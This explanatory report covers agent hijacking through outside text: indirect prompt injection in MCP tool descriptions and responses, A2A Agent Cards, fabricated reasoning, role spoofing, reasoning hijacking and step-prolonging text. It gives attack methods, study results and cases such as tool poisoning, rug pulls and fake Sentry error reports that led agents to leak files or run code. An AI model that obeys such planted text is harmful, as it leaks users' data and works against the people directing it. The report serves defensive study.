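# How other agents and protocol responses can hijack an AI agent's reasoning during a task

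## How an agent works through a task and where outside text comes in

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads, decides on a step, acts through a tool, then reads the result and decides again. People use agents to write software, search company records and buy things. Much of what an agent reads comes from web pages, tool outputs and agents that other companies run, rather than from its user or developer. This text can change what the agent does next even when the user's request stays the same. An agent is hijacked when someone without the authority to direct it changes its decisions. The best-known method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read during its work.

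*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in input from its surroundings, keeps state from one turn to the next, makes and carries out plans, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. Chu argues that input and output filters are enough to protect a language model on its own, because it takes one input and gives one output. This overstates how well filters work, but they do protect an agent less well, because harm can come from a combination of steps that the agent had permission to take individually.

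In this invented example, a user asks an assistant to book the cheapest refundable hotel in Porto for three nights. The assistant is an agent with one tool that looks up prices and another that makes bookings. It can also consult a software travel agent run by another company. Three hotels have rooms: the Breva at €118 a night with no refunds, the Alba at €140 with free cancellation, and the Corvo at €171, also with free cancellation. The assistant should book the Alba because it is the cheaper of the two refundable hotels.

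### The loop

The assistant gets there in steps, and each step has the same four parts.

1. An ordinary program around the model assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will have before it. At the start this is the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools.
2. The model reads the context, writes out some reasoning and chooses an action. It might choose to call the price tool for Porto on the given dates.
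3. The program carries out the call. The model cannot contact anything itself; it only produces text that names a tool and supplies the arguments.
4. The program adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again with a longer context than before.

The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a call, or when the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

At every step, the model works from the whole context, which is its only source of information apart from its training. A sentence that came in with the first price result is still there when the assistant chooses how to pay, unless the program has cut or summarized it. The context also includes the model's earlier reasoning. If the model wrote at the third step that the Alba was full, based on a tool result, then by the sixth step that claim appears among the model's own notes, with its source further up in the context.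 The model also decides when to stop by reading the context. In a basic loop, no separate component checks that a room in Porto is actually booked under the user's name.

### Roles and the order of authority

The program labels each part of the context with a role. "System" marks the developer's instructions, "user" the request, "assistant" the model's own output and "tool" the results of tool calls. Many models also put their reasoning under a separate label.

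*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, sets out how these roles should rank, with system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs last. Under this scheme, a model should follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and disregard those that conflict with them. If the hotel assistant's developer has set a spending cap, the user should not be able to override it, and nothing ranked below the user should override the user's requirement that the booking be "refundable". An instruction in a price result to book somewhere else has no authority, and the assistant should treat it as information about what the result contained.

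Developers train models to follow the hierarchy, but the loop does not enforce it. The role labels are part of the input, like the rest of the text, and a model can internally treat a passage as belonging to a role other than its labelled one, which researchers call role confusion. Even a perfectly trained model could still be misled by a false price, because the hierarchy ranks instructions and a price is not an instruction. The false price arrives in the tool role, as a correct one would.

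### What MCP carries

Most of the text in the tool role reaches an agent through some agreed format. One widely used format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes its three components. The host is the AI application, the client is the part of the host that sends requests, and the server is the program that offers tools and data. The current version dates from July 28, 2026, when the MCP maintainers (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across the protocol's main software kits. In November they set March 30, 2027 as the target for the next version.

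A client may begin by asking a server what it offers. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), the reply can include an "instructions" field with free-form guidance for the model on how to use the server. The protocol's documentation for C# developers gives the system prompt as an example of where a client could put this guidance. Text from an outside company would then appear under the label with the highest authority. The reply can also give the server's name and version, but the server reports these itself and the protocol does not verify them, so clients should not rely on them for security decisions.

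The client next sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of its inputs, each of which can have its own description. The client puts all of this into the context so that the model can pick a tool. The server can change the list later and notify the client. Once the model has picked a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a result can hold text, images, audio, links and whole embedded files. Clients should also pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again, so the wording of an error message is meant to influence the model's next step.

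A server can also return structured data and publish a schema that the client should check each result against. For the price tool, this check can confirm that the price field holds a number, but not that the number is the Alba's actual price.

Most of the July version's revisions, listed in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), concern sessions, routing, caching and authorization, and none of them changes the basic way descriptions and results reach the model as text. One revision does put somewhat more text into the context. The protocol no longer keeps a session between calls, so a server that has to remember something, such as a half-finished booking, returns an identifier that the model must pass back in the next call. When a tool needs something from the user partway through, such as a confirmation, the server now replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the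 call with the answer attached.

Under the specification, clients must treat a tool's annotations (optional properties that describe its behavior) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Clients should also check results before passing them to the model, and a human should always be able to refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a product can follow the protocol and still pass results to the model unchecked.

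### What A2A carries

The assistant reaches the other company's travel agent through a different standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. The current version, 1.0, dates from March 12, 2026. MCP standardizes how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardizes how one agent delegates work to another (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). By design, the assistant cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

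The assistant sees four kinds of object. An Agent Card lists the remote agent's provider, skills and address. A message carries text, files or structured data in either direction. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier, a state and a history. An artifact is the task's output, which here might be a list of refundable rooms.

A host agent uses Agent Cards before it delegates anything. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) traces a booking request through one A2A system, in which the host agent gave its model the system prompt with the user's request, the full text of every stored Agent Card, and the available tools so that the model could plan. The protocol does not require this design. But a card describes skills in names, tags and examples, and Ghumare points out that matching a task to a skill therefore takes either a model's judgement or a routing table that the developer writes.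 A model that does the matching has to read the card. Ghumare advises treating the card as untrusted input. A provider can sign its card, but the signature shows only which key holder issued it and that nobody has altered it since.

A2A messages also have roles, but their meanings differ from those of the model's roles. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, assigns the role "user" to any message from the client to the server and "agent" to any message from the server to the client. When the hotel assistant writes to the travel agent, its message has the role "user" even though no human typed it, because the role indicates only the message's direction and not whose wishes the text expresses.

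A task also has a state: submitted, working, completed, failed, canceled, rejected, or waiting for further input or authorization. The remote agent changes the state and can attach a message to each change. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, it can also stop midway to request more input, which the client supplies in a new message on the same task. The travel agent can therefore send the assistant text several times while the work is still going on. "Completed" means that the task finished successfully, but the assistant is relying on the travel agent's report that it did.

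### Orchestrators and sub-agents

In the Porto case, the assistant is an orchestrator, which holds the user's task and hands part of it to another agent. The travel agent is a sub-agent, which does that part and reports back. Each runs its own loop with its own context. The travel agent might read forty hotel pages and return three sentences, and only those sentences enter the assistant's context. If one of the pages misled the travel agent, the assistant receives the result in the travel agent's words, with no trace of the page.

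Sub-agents often belong to the same developer as the orchestrator, but others are run by outside companies, and a program may not treat the two kinds differently. Microsoft (2026) advertises that developers using its agent software can swap a local agent for a remote A2A one without changing the code that calls it. The calling code can therefore stay the same even when part of the work moves to another company. People also have trouble seeing what other agents do. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that an approval screen may show one agent's broad intention and hide the payments and database changes that other agents make on its behalf. They drafted their list of threats with generative AI and had an expert review it, so this is a plausible concern about design, not a measurement of how often the problem occurs.

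### Four things that outside text can change

All of these routes bring text into the context the model uses to make decisions. The hotel case shows four things the text can do there.

The assistant's goal can change. For example, it might stop looking for a hotel and start collecting the user's saved passport details, or buy insurance that nobody requested. A reviewer who compares the assistant's actions with the request has a fair chance of noticing the change.

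Outside text can change the facts an agent works from. Suppose the price tool falsely lists the Alba as full, so the assistant books the Corvo at €171 and the user pays €93 more over three nights. The assistant pursued the right goal and reasoned correctly from what it read, so a reviewer who studied its reasoning would find nothing wrong. Only a second source on the Alba's rooms would reveal the error.

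Outside text can also change the criteria an assistant uses to choose. Suppose the Breva gives guests who cancel a voucher for a future stay, and the travel agent's reply counts vouchers as refunds. The Breva, at €118, then becomes the cheapest "refundable" hotel. Every price is accurate and the assistant is still trying to find what the user asked for, but "refundable" now includes hotels that only give vouchers.

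Last, the assistant judges whether the task is finished. The travel agent reports the booking as completed when the hotel is only holding the room until the evening. The assistant passes this on to the user and stops, so it never takes the later steps in which it might have found the error.

A change in one of the four can cause a change in another. For example, a false report that the Alba is full might lead the assistant to drop refunds as a criterion altogether. It helps to ask whether the fact or the criterion changed first.

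### Hijacking, mistakes and corrections

Some bad bookings result from errors rather than hijacking. The price tool may list the Alba as full because its data is a day old. The assistant then sees the same text and makes the same booking as it would after a deliberate lie, but nobody set out to steer it. The assistant may also misread a cancellation deadline, with no outsider involved.

Changing course is sometimes right. Suppose the travel agent points out that the Alba adds a charge of €40 a night, which brings it to €180 and makes the Corvo the cheapest refundable hotel after all. The assistant should switch to the Corvo. The travel agent has no more authority over the booking than an attacker would, but the fact it supplied is true and changes which hotel meets the user's own criterion.

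This makes it hard to build a safeguard. An assistant that never changed its decisions because of outside text would have no reason to consult a price tool. A better rule is that the assistant may take facts from outside text but never instructions. That would stop a travel agent that tells the assistant to choose the Corvo, but not one that lies about the Alba. The lie differs from the stale record in intent, and both differ from the useful correction in being false, but the assistant cannot determine intent or truth from the text alone. Researchers who plant the text in an experiment know which case they have, while the operator of a live system has to work it out.

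The standard industry list of such risks, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, divides them differently. OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs common software weaknesses, published it in December 2025. Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) covers changed goals and also changed criteria, since it extends to how an agent selects and decides. Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) is the closest match for false facts. Other entries are defined by the route an attack takes. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) covers tools and Agent Cards from third parties, and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) covers messages between agents. Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) covers what a redirected agent may then do with the tools it legitimately has. A false report that the work is finished has no entry of its own. It is closest to Cascading Failures (ASI08) when other agents build on the report, and to Human-Agent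 Trust Exploitation (ASI09) when a person does.

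## Why a model can mistake outside text for an instruction or its own reasoning

Under the instruction hierarchy, a model should disregard a command that arrives in a tool result. To do that, it has to recognize that the text came from a tool and then act accordingly. It can fail at the first step by mistaking the text for a user message or its own conclusion, or at the second by recognizing the source and complying anyway. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so researchers have looked inside models to tell the two apart.

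### Measuring the role a model assigns to text

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give the most direct evidence that models mistake one role for another. They argue that models judge who is speaking mainly from how a passage sounds, and much less from its role label. They measured this with role probes. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer of its network holds a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. A role probe is a simple classifier that reads the hidden state and gives a probability for each of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning.

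Such a probe is hard to train on real conversations because label and style go together. Text labeled as reasoning, for example, also reads like reasoning, so the probe might learn only the style. Ye and colleagues instead put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of the five labels, so the probe could tell the roles apart only by the label's effect on the hidden state.

Their main measure is CoTness, after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning:

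CoTness(t) = P(CoT | h_t)

Here t is a token and h_t is its hidden state. CoTness is the probe's estimate of the probability that the model represents the token as part of its own reasoning. Userness and Toolness are the same measure for the user and tool roles.

The first test ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. When the researchers removed all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user labels, the reasoning again scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The probe had learned from labels alone, but a wrong label barely changed its scores when the text's style matched a different role.

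One conversation is weak evidence, so they ran a broader test on 200 real conversations and four models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. This time they put text written by users under the tool label, where an injected command would appear. The text's Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and its Toolness never exceeded 20%.

These readings show that style and label shift the hidden state in the same direction and that style shifts it further. The true label may still be encoded in a part of the hidden state that the probe does not measure but the model could use.

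### From a misread role to a successful attack

To find out whether misread roles matter in practice, Ye and colleagues placed fabricated reasoning in user messages and web pages and checked whether models acted on it as if it were their own. They tested six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. In the chat version, which used 313 harmful requests, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time overall. It succeeded 17% to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 models and more than 80% of the time on the others. Without the fabricated reasoning, the success rate was no higher than 4% on any of the six.

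In the agent version, the agent had to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to send out a secret file. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it reached 26%. Adding fabricated reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. The chat attack also worked 74% to 92% of the time on three models from other companies (GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2).

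Two further chat experiments help explain why. In one, fabricated reasoning based on absurd grounds, such as the color of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible grounds. The models were apparently not evaluating the argument as they might evaluate a stranger's. In the other, a second model rewrote the passages to keep the argument but remove phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning. Attack success fell from 61% to 10%, and average CoTness fell from 79% to 29%. Before the rewrite, the fabricated passages had scored higher than the models' genuine reasoning, which averaged 68%.

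Ye and colleagues tested ordinary injected commands in 1,000 attempts with an agent. They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it, which in some versions claimed that the user had written what followed. The command succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Among the versions that claimed to come from the user, those with higher Userness still succeeded more often, so the claim alone does not explain the pattern.

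The rewriting experiment is good evidence that style affects success. It is less direct evidence that style does so by changing the perceived role, because the researchers changed the text and did not directly change the hidden state. Wording that raises Userness might also raise compliance in some other way. The researchers also ran the probes only on models with published weights and 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the evidence for GPT-5 and o4-mini comes from their behavior, without internal measurements.

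### Newer models and other cues

The problem persists in newer models. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) tested systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program around each model separates messages with special markers that outside text cannot contain. If a web page imitates a marker, the model receives the imitation as ordinary characters. In principle, a model could therefore always identify the correct role by looking back to the last real marker.

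The researchers planted in tool results text that sounded like a user and imitated the formatting of a user's message. In simple tasks involving email, calendars and bank accounts, the planted requests were harmless and of the same kind as the user's own. Agents carried them out more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time.

They also used AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks with planted attacks, some of them plainly malicious. They compared how often a model performed the attacker's task when its user asked for it and when a tool result did. The rates were 49.8% and 47.8% for GPT-5.4 and 28.6% and 29.7% for Claude Opus 5, so the source made almost no difference for either model. Claude Opus 4.8 did better, at 34.8% for user requests and 22.0% for tool results. The attacker in these tests could insert any characters, so a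 product that filters tool results before the model reads them would stop some of these attempts.

Edelman and colleagues also separated the two kinds of cue by asking models whether a given snippet had come from a tool. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than imitated formatting did, while Gemini 3.6 Flash was fooled more often by formatting and hardly ever by content. Style is therefore only part of the explanation. Several cues correlate with roles in ordinary training data, and different models seem to have learned to rely on different ones.

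Position is another such cue. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied the position and role of identical instructions given to 14 open-weight models and scored almost 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. When the instructions came in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. When an operator's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model followed the later instructions more often, while the gpt-oss models followed the policy more often.

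In one trial, five sources each asked for a different way of capitalizing field names, and Qwen3-8B followed the tool result. The trials tested everyday conflicts rather than attacks, but the user would seldom have learned of the conflicts. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies in two-way conflicts mentioned the disagreement or hedged about it.

Role probes have had only modest success on newer open models. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) trained them by the same method on a Qwen and a Gemma model and scored how much untrusted text resembled system text inside the model. AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups, ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This exploratory test used user messages, so it does not directly repeat the Userness result for tool outputs.

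### Whether models know the source and comply anyway

The rival explanation is that models correctly represent where text came from but fail to act on it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for something like this in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes on eight open-weight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. The probes read the hidden state just before the model began its response. They scored between 0.934 and 0.979 AUROC on attacks, tasks and system instructions absent from their training data.

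Dong and colleagues still found the signal when they searched specifically for attacks that worked. They call this a knowledge–action gap. When the probe detected an injection, they then inserted a short piece of cautionary reasoning before the model's own. Attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B, so the models were evidently able to resist when prompted to.

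However, detecting an injection is different from knowing who wrote it. A sudden, unrelated request could leave a trace in the hidden state even if the model thought the request came from its user. The cautionary reasoning might also have worked by correcting the model's belief about who wrote the text, which would fit role confusion just as well.

They also tested 128 descriptions of what the probes might be detecting, by asking the models about each one at the start of their reasoning. For both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the best match was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. A model that represents this has correctly identified the source of the directive, though the question itself may have prompted the model to check.

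In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied how a model goes from recognizing an instruction to acting on it. They wrote prompts in which the same command was either to be carried out or to be summarized. A probe could tell the two apart at 0.924 AUROC in Qwen-2.5-7B, even when the formatting was misleading. They then edited the model's hidden state along the direction that separated instructions from data. Edits at layers 8 to 16 never changed which tool the model chose, while edits at layers 18 to 22 changed it in 82% to 98% of cases. The distinction was readable in the network before it had much effect on the choice, so a model could correctly distinguish instructions from data and still not use that distinction when choosing a tool.

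None of the text in those prompts was disguised as anything else, so they provide little evidence about imitation. Yu and colleagues also tried the edit on simulated attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where it left attack success close to the original 34.6%. An edit based on the difference between hijacked and resisted runs lowered attack success to 21.2%. If a misread role were the whole cause, correcting it should have helped more. But a direction learned from simple prompts may not carry over to long tasks.

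*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker support for the rival explanation. When the system message and the user conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message only 10% of the time. A probe on the model's hidden state predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from the type of conflict and its wording alone. But a model could settle on a side without representing who said what.

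Edelman and colleagues asked two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, who had sent each part of a tool message. The models named the wrong sender for the injections that fooled them and the right one otherwise. Role confusion predicts this result, but the evidence is not conclusive, because a further injected instruction could make the models name the right sender while still obeying the attacker.

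Both failures probably occur. Models often seem to misidentify the source of injected text when it imitates a role. When the text is a plain command, open models often detect that something is wrong but follow it anyway. A decisive test would measure both failures in the same runs and then correct each one separately.

### What training models to respect roles has achieved

AI labs have made models much harder to redirect with familiar attacks. In OpenAI's 2025 model cards, which Ye and colleagues used as their baseline, standard jailbreaks succeeded against the six models 4% of the time or less. Those figures cover requests typed by a user, so they are weak evidence of how models handle tool results.

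The clearest figures on the instruction hierarchy come from a training dataset that OpenAI released in March 2026 (*Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs*, 2026). Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues explain in *IH-Challenge* (2026) that this training can easily go wrong. A model may fail a test because it followed an instruction badly rather than because it ranked the sources wrongly, and it can score well by refusing too much. The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, and generated new attacks during training. Its average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of ability.

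The trained model also reached the ceiling of OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker can keep trying new ones. An average of 94.1% also leaves a failure rate of about 6%, which matters for an agent that reads thousands of outside documents. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) also reports gains from training models to reason about which instruction ranks higher. Performance on conflicting instructions improved by about 20 percentage points, and attack success fell by up to 20 points.

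Ye and colleagues argue that such training mostly teaches models to recognize known attacks and doesn't change how they perceive roles. An experiment by Edelman and colleagues gives this some support. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to identify the sender despite misleading content, and it did so very well, even on examples it had not seen. But its accuracy against imitated formatting rose to 36.2% at best. Training against imitated formatting also did not improve accuracy against misleading content.

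A very small model that they built from scratch suggests why. After ordinary training, it relied on an unreliable shortcut, identifying roles from nearby words. Training against misleading content replaced this with another unreliable shortcut, using the most recent word that named a role, whether or not a real marker came before it. Guo and colleagues trained their model against a much wider and changing range of attacks, so it may have learned something more general, but their scores alone cannot show whether it did.

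Ye and colleagues also expect that a model that learns to discount any text that reads like reasoning will discount its own reasoning too, if it cannot distinguish that reasoning from an imitation. Guo and colleagues report a small loss of ability, which suggests that this problem has been manageable so far.

### When the task stays the same and the criteria change

A model that always perceived roles correctly could still be misled about how to do its task. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) distinguish this from the better-known goal hijacking, in which outside text replaces the task, so that an agent asked to summarize emails starts forwarding them. In reasoning hijacking, the user's task stays the same, but outside text changes the criteria the model uses to decide it. Their definition excludes injected text that overrides the task or tells the model which answer to give.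 The hotel assistant in Porto that begins to count vouchers as refunds fits this description.

They tested three decisions: whether an email was spam, whether a comment was toxic and whether a review was negative. The attack added false criteria to the text being judged, along with a worked argument that applied them. They measured the share of a model's originally correct answers that the attack reversed. For Gemma-3-27B, this was between 93.7% and 96.1%, depending on the task, and for the much smaller Qwen3-4B, between 78.2% and 92.7%. With the criteria but no worked argument, the share for Gemma fell to between 45.5% and 58.2%. The fabricated reasoning therefore accounted for much of the attack's success, as it did for Ye and colleagues. Without role probes, though, we can't tell whether the models took the reasoning for their own or simply found it convincing.

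To check whether the models were still doing the original task, Liu and colleagues gave Gemma four extra instructions, such as to answer in a particular format. Under attack, it followed three of the four 98% of the time, almost as often as it did without an attack. Under the goal-hijacking attacks used for comparison, it followed each instruction at most half the time. A check that only tests whether the agent is still working on the user's task would therefore pass most of the wrong answers caused by the first attack.

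Warnings in the prompt barely helped Gemma, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train models to ignore commands in data, did better. The attack succeeded 47% to 59% of the time with StruQ. With SecAlign, it succeeded 15% of the time for comments, 23% for reviews and 55% for spam. Liu and colleagues present this as a blind spot in such defenses, which is fair for spam but overstated for the other two tasks. Training models to ignore false instructions seems to partly protect them against false criteria too.

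All of these were single classification decisions with a fixed set of answers. An agent on a long task might find evidence that a criterion is false, or it might keep applying it through many later steps. The study tested neither possibility, so its success rates can't be assumed to hold for agents.

### Changing an agent's judgment that it has finished

An agent's decision to stop also depends on what it has read. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied outside text that makes an agent believe its work is incomplete, so it continues when it should stop. The researchers ran agents built on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and GLM-5, through 60 tasks that require several steps and tools. They measured the effect by dividing the number of steps an agent took under attack by the number it took normally.

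Ten kinds of manually written text, ranging from false progress reports to claims of authority, made the agents take 2.33 times as many steps on average. Praise for the agent's progress had the largest average effect, at 2.71 times, even though such praise contains no false fact about the task and need not read as an order. An automated system that adapted the text to each model raised the overall average to 3.57 times, with a maximum of 25 times.

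Tasks with a checkable answer were generally harder to prolong. Claims of authority multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics, where the agent could more easily confirm that it had finished. Vulnerability also varied by model, but Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about which models were the most and least vulnerable. Their table gives averages from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini, but in the text they name GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Pro as the two extremes.

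These experiments used simulated tools. This kept broken pages and other accidents from affecting the counts, but it also makes the figures only a rough guide to live systems. The main harm here is wasted time and money, which a step limit would cap. Outside text can also cause an agent to stop too early, which can do more damage because the user believes the work is done. A step limit would not prevent this, and the LoopTrap experiments did not measure it.

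## Poisoned tool descriptions and tool responses

An MCP server supplies text that the model reads when it plans, when it calls a tool and when it handles the response. An attacker who builds a malicious server or breaks into a legitimate one can rewrite that text. What the attacker can change and how likely the user is to notice both depend on the stage.

### What a server can alter at each stage

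During planning, the context holds the names and descriptions of every connected server's tools. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to abuse them. A hostile server can give its tool nearly the same name as a legitimate one, praise the tool so that the model prefers it, or put instructions unrelated to the tool in the description. In the Porto example, the price tool's description could tell the assistant to do something else before every booking. Many clients show only the tool's name or a short summary, so users never see this text.

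When the agent calls a tool, it fills in the inputs the server defined. A price tool needs a city and dates, but a hostile version could also ask for the user's passport number. The user can catch this if the client shows the full call before asking for approval. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven clients in November 2025. Claude Desktop and Cline listed every input in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. Huang and colleagues also warn that people who approve calls frequently tend to stop reading them.

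The server writes the response after the tool runs. It can include a forged message from the user, a false error listing steps the agent must take before the tool will work, or a referral to another hostile tool. The tool's description and inputs may be harmless, so checking them beforehand would not reveal the attack. The user often sees only the agent's final answer.

### Descriptions poisoned from the start

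The security company Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning" on April 1, 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two demonstrations on Cursor, a coding assistant. In the first, a server offered an addition tool whose description contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a configuration file and a private login key and passed both to the server through an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input.

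The second demonstration connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a hostile server. The hostile tool's description caused the agent to send every email to the attacker through the trusted email tool, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent did not need to call the hostile tool, so a log of its calls could list only trusted tools, with the wrong address in the inputs as the only sign of the attack.

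Both were researchers' demonstrations, with no real victims. Seven months later, Huang and colleagues tried a close copy of the first one, along with three other attacks, on seven current clients. Cursor still handed over the files, and the other three attacks worked on it too. Across all 28 combinations of client and attack, the attacks fully succeeded in five, partly succeeded in seven and failed in 16.

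Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their evidence is thin, because Cursor ran its default selection of models while most other clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also say several attacks failed because the model refused. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions.

### Descriptions changed after approval

A server can change a tool's description after a security team has carefully reviewed and approved it. Invariant Labs called this a "rug pull". The model processes the new description just as it would one that was hostile from the start, but users may trust the tool because of an approval that applied to different text.

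In June 2026, Microsoft described how a poisoned tool description could leak a finance department's invoice data. An agent helps analysts with supplier invoices and uses a third-party MCP server to check bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves the server, but nobody does a separate security review. Later, a developer updates the server, adding hidden instructions to the tool's description without changing its name or visible summary. The update does not trigger a new approval. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the last 30 unpaid invoices and sends a summary to the server along with its normal request. The analyst sees only the server's plausible answer.

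Every step was within the agent's permissions, since the analyst was entitled to see the invoices and the company had approved the server that received them. Checking permissions alone would therefore not have detected the theft.

Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and says attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it names no victim and gives no details of any case. Its account is therefore weaker evidence than a documented incident, though Microsoft does investigate attacks on its customers. It also sells the security products it recommends.

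Invariant Labs recommends that the client "pin" each tool by storing a fingerprint of the approved description and checking the description against it before use. Ten days after its first disclosure, the company released a scanner that looks for poisoned descriptions and for changes after approval (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). Pinning detects legitimate updates as well as malicious ones, so someone still has to review each change. It doesn't protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it, or against poisoned responses, which can't be pinned because responses normally differ from one call to the next.

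### Poisoned responses that arrive midway

A legitimate server can also pass on malicious text. Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software, and some developers let coding agents read those reports through its MCP server. Websites publish the key that their software uses to submit errors, so outsiders can submit them too. In Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), researchers submitted error reports containing instructions that looked like Sentry's own advice. Sentry's server returned the reports as ordinary tool responses. When developers asked their agents to fix the errors, the agents ran Tenet's code with the developers' privileges.

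Muncaster (2026) reported in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the attack worked 85% of the time across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

In this demonstration, agents at more than 100 real companies ran Tenet's test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. Tenet also found 2,388 organizations whose published keys left them open to the attack. It did not report any criminal use. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

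Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. Sentry has a point, since an error-tracking service has to accept text from software it doesn't control. But the filter will not stop an attacker who words the report differently.

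### What two benchmarks measured

MCP Security Bench covers all three stages. Zhang and colleagues collected 304 working tools from a public MCP platform and altered copies of them to make 405 attack tools. They combined these with 65 user tasks and six attacker goals, such as stealing a phone number from a private file, to produce 2,000 attack instances. Five of the 12 attack types use a single method, and the other seven combine two. The agents ran real tools, and the researchers checked the workspace afterward to see whether the attacker had achieved the goal.

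The attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average across ten models, ranging from 19.74% for Llama 3.1 8B to 60.94% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Instructions hidden in tool descriptions worked 20.21% of the time. Tool responses that impersonated the user worked 45.69% of the time, and those that reported false errors worked 39.21% of the time. Malicious text planted in data that a legitimate tool retrieved worked 20% of the time.

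The highest rate, 76.50%, was for tools that asked for an unnecessary input, which was only the name of the language model the agent was running on. Revealing that name leaks very little, and an agent that does so might still refuse to hand over a password.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested only poisoned descriptions. The researchers used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total, and wrote 1,348 test cases with the help of language models. In each case, they added a poisoned tool to the list of tools and gave the model an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the model then proposed using one of the server's legitimate tools for the attacker's purpose. The researchers did not examine the effects of the proposed calls.

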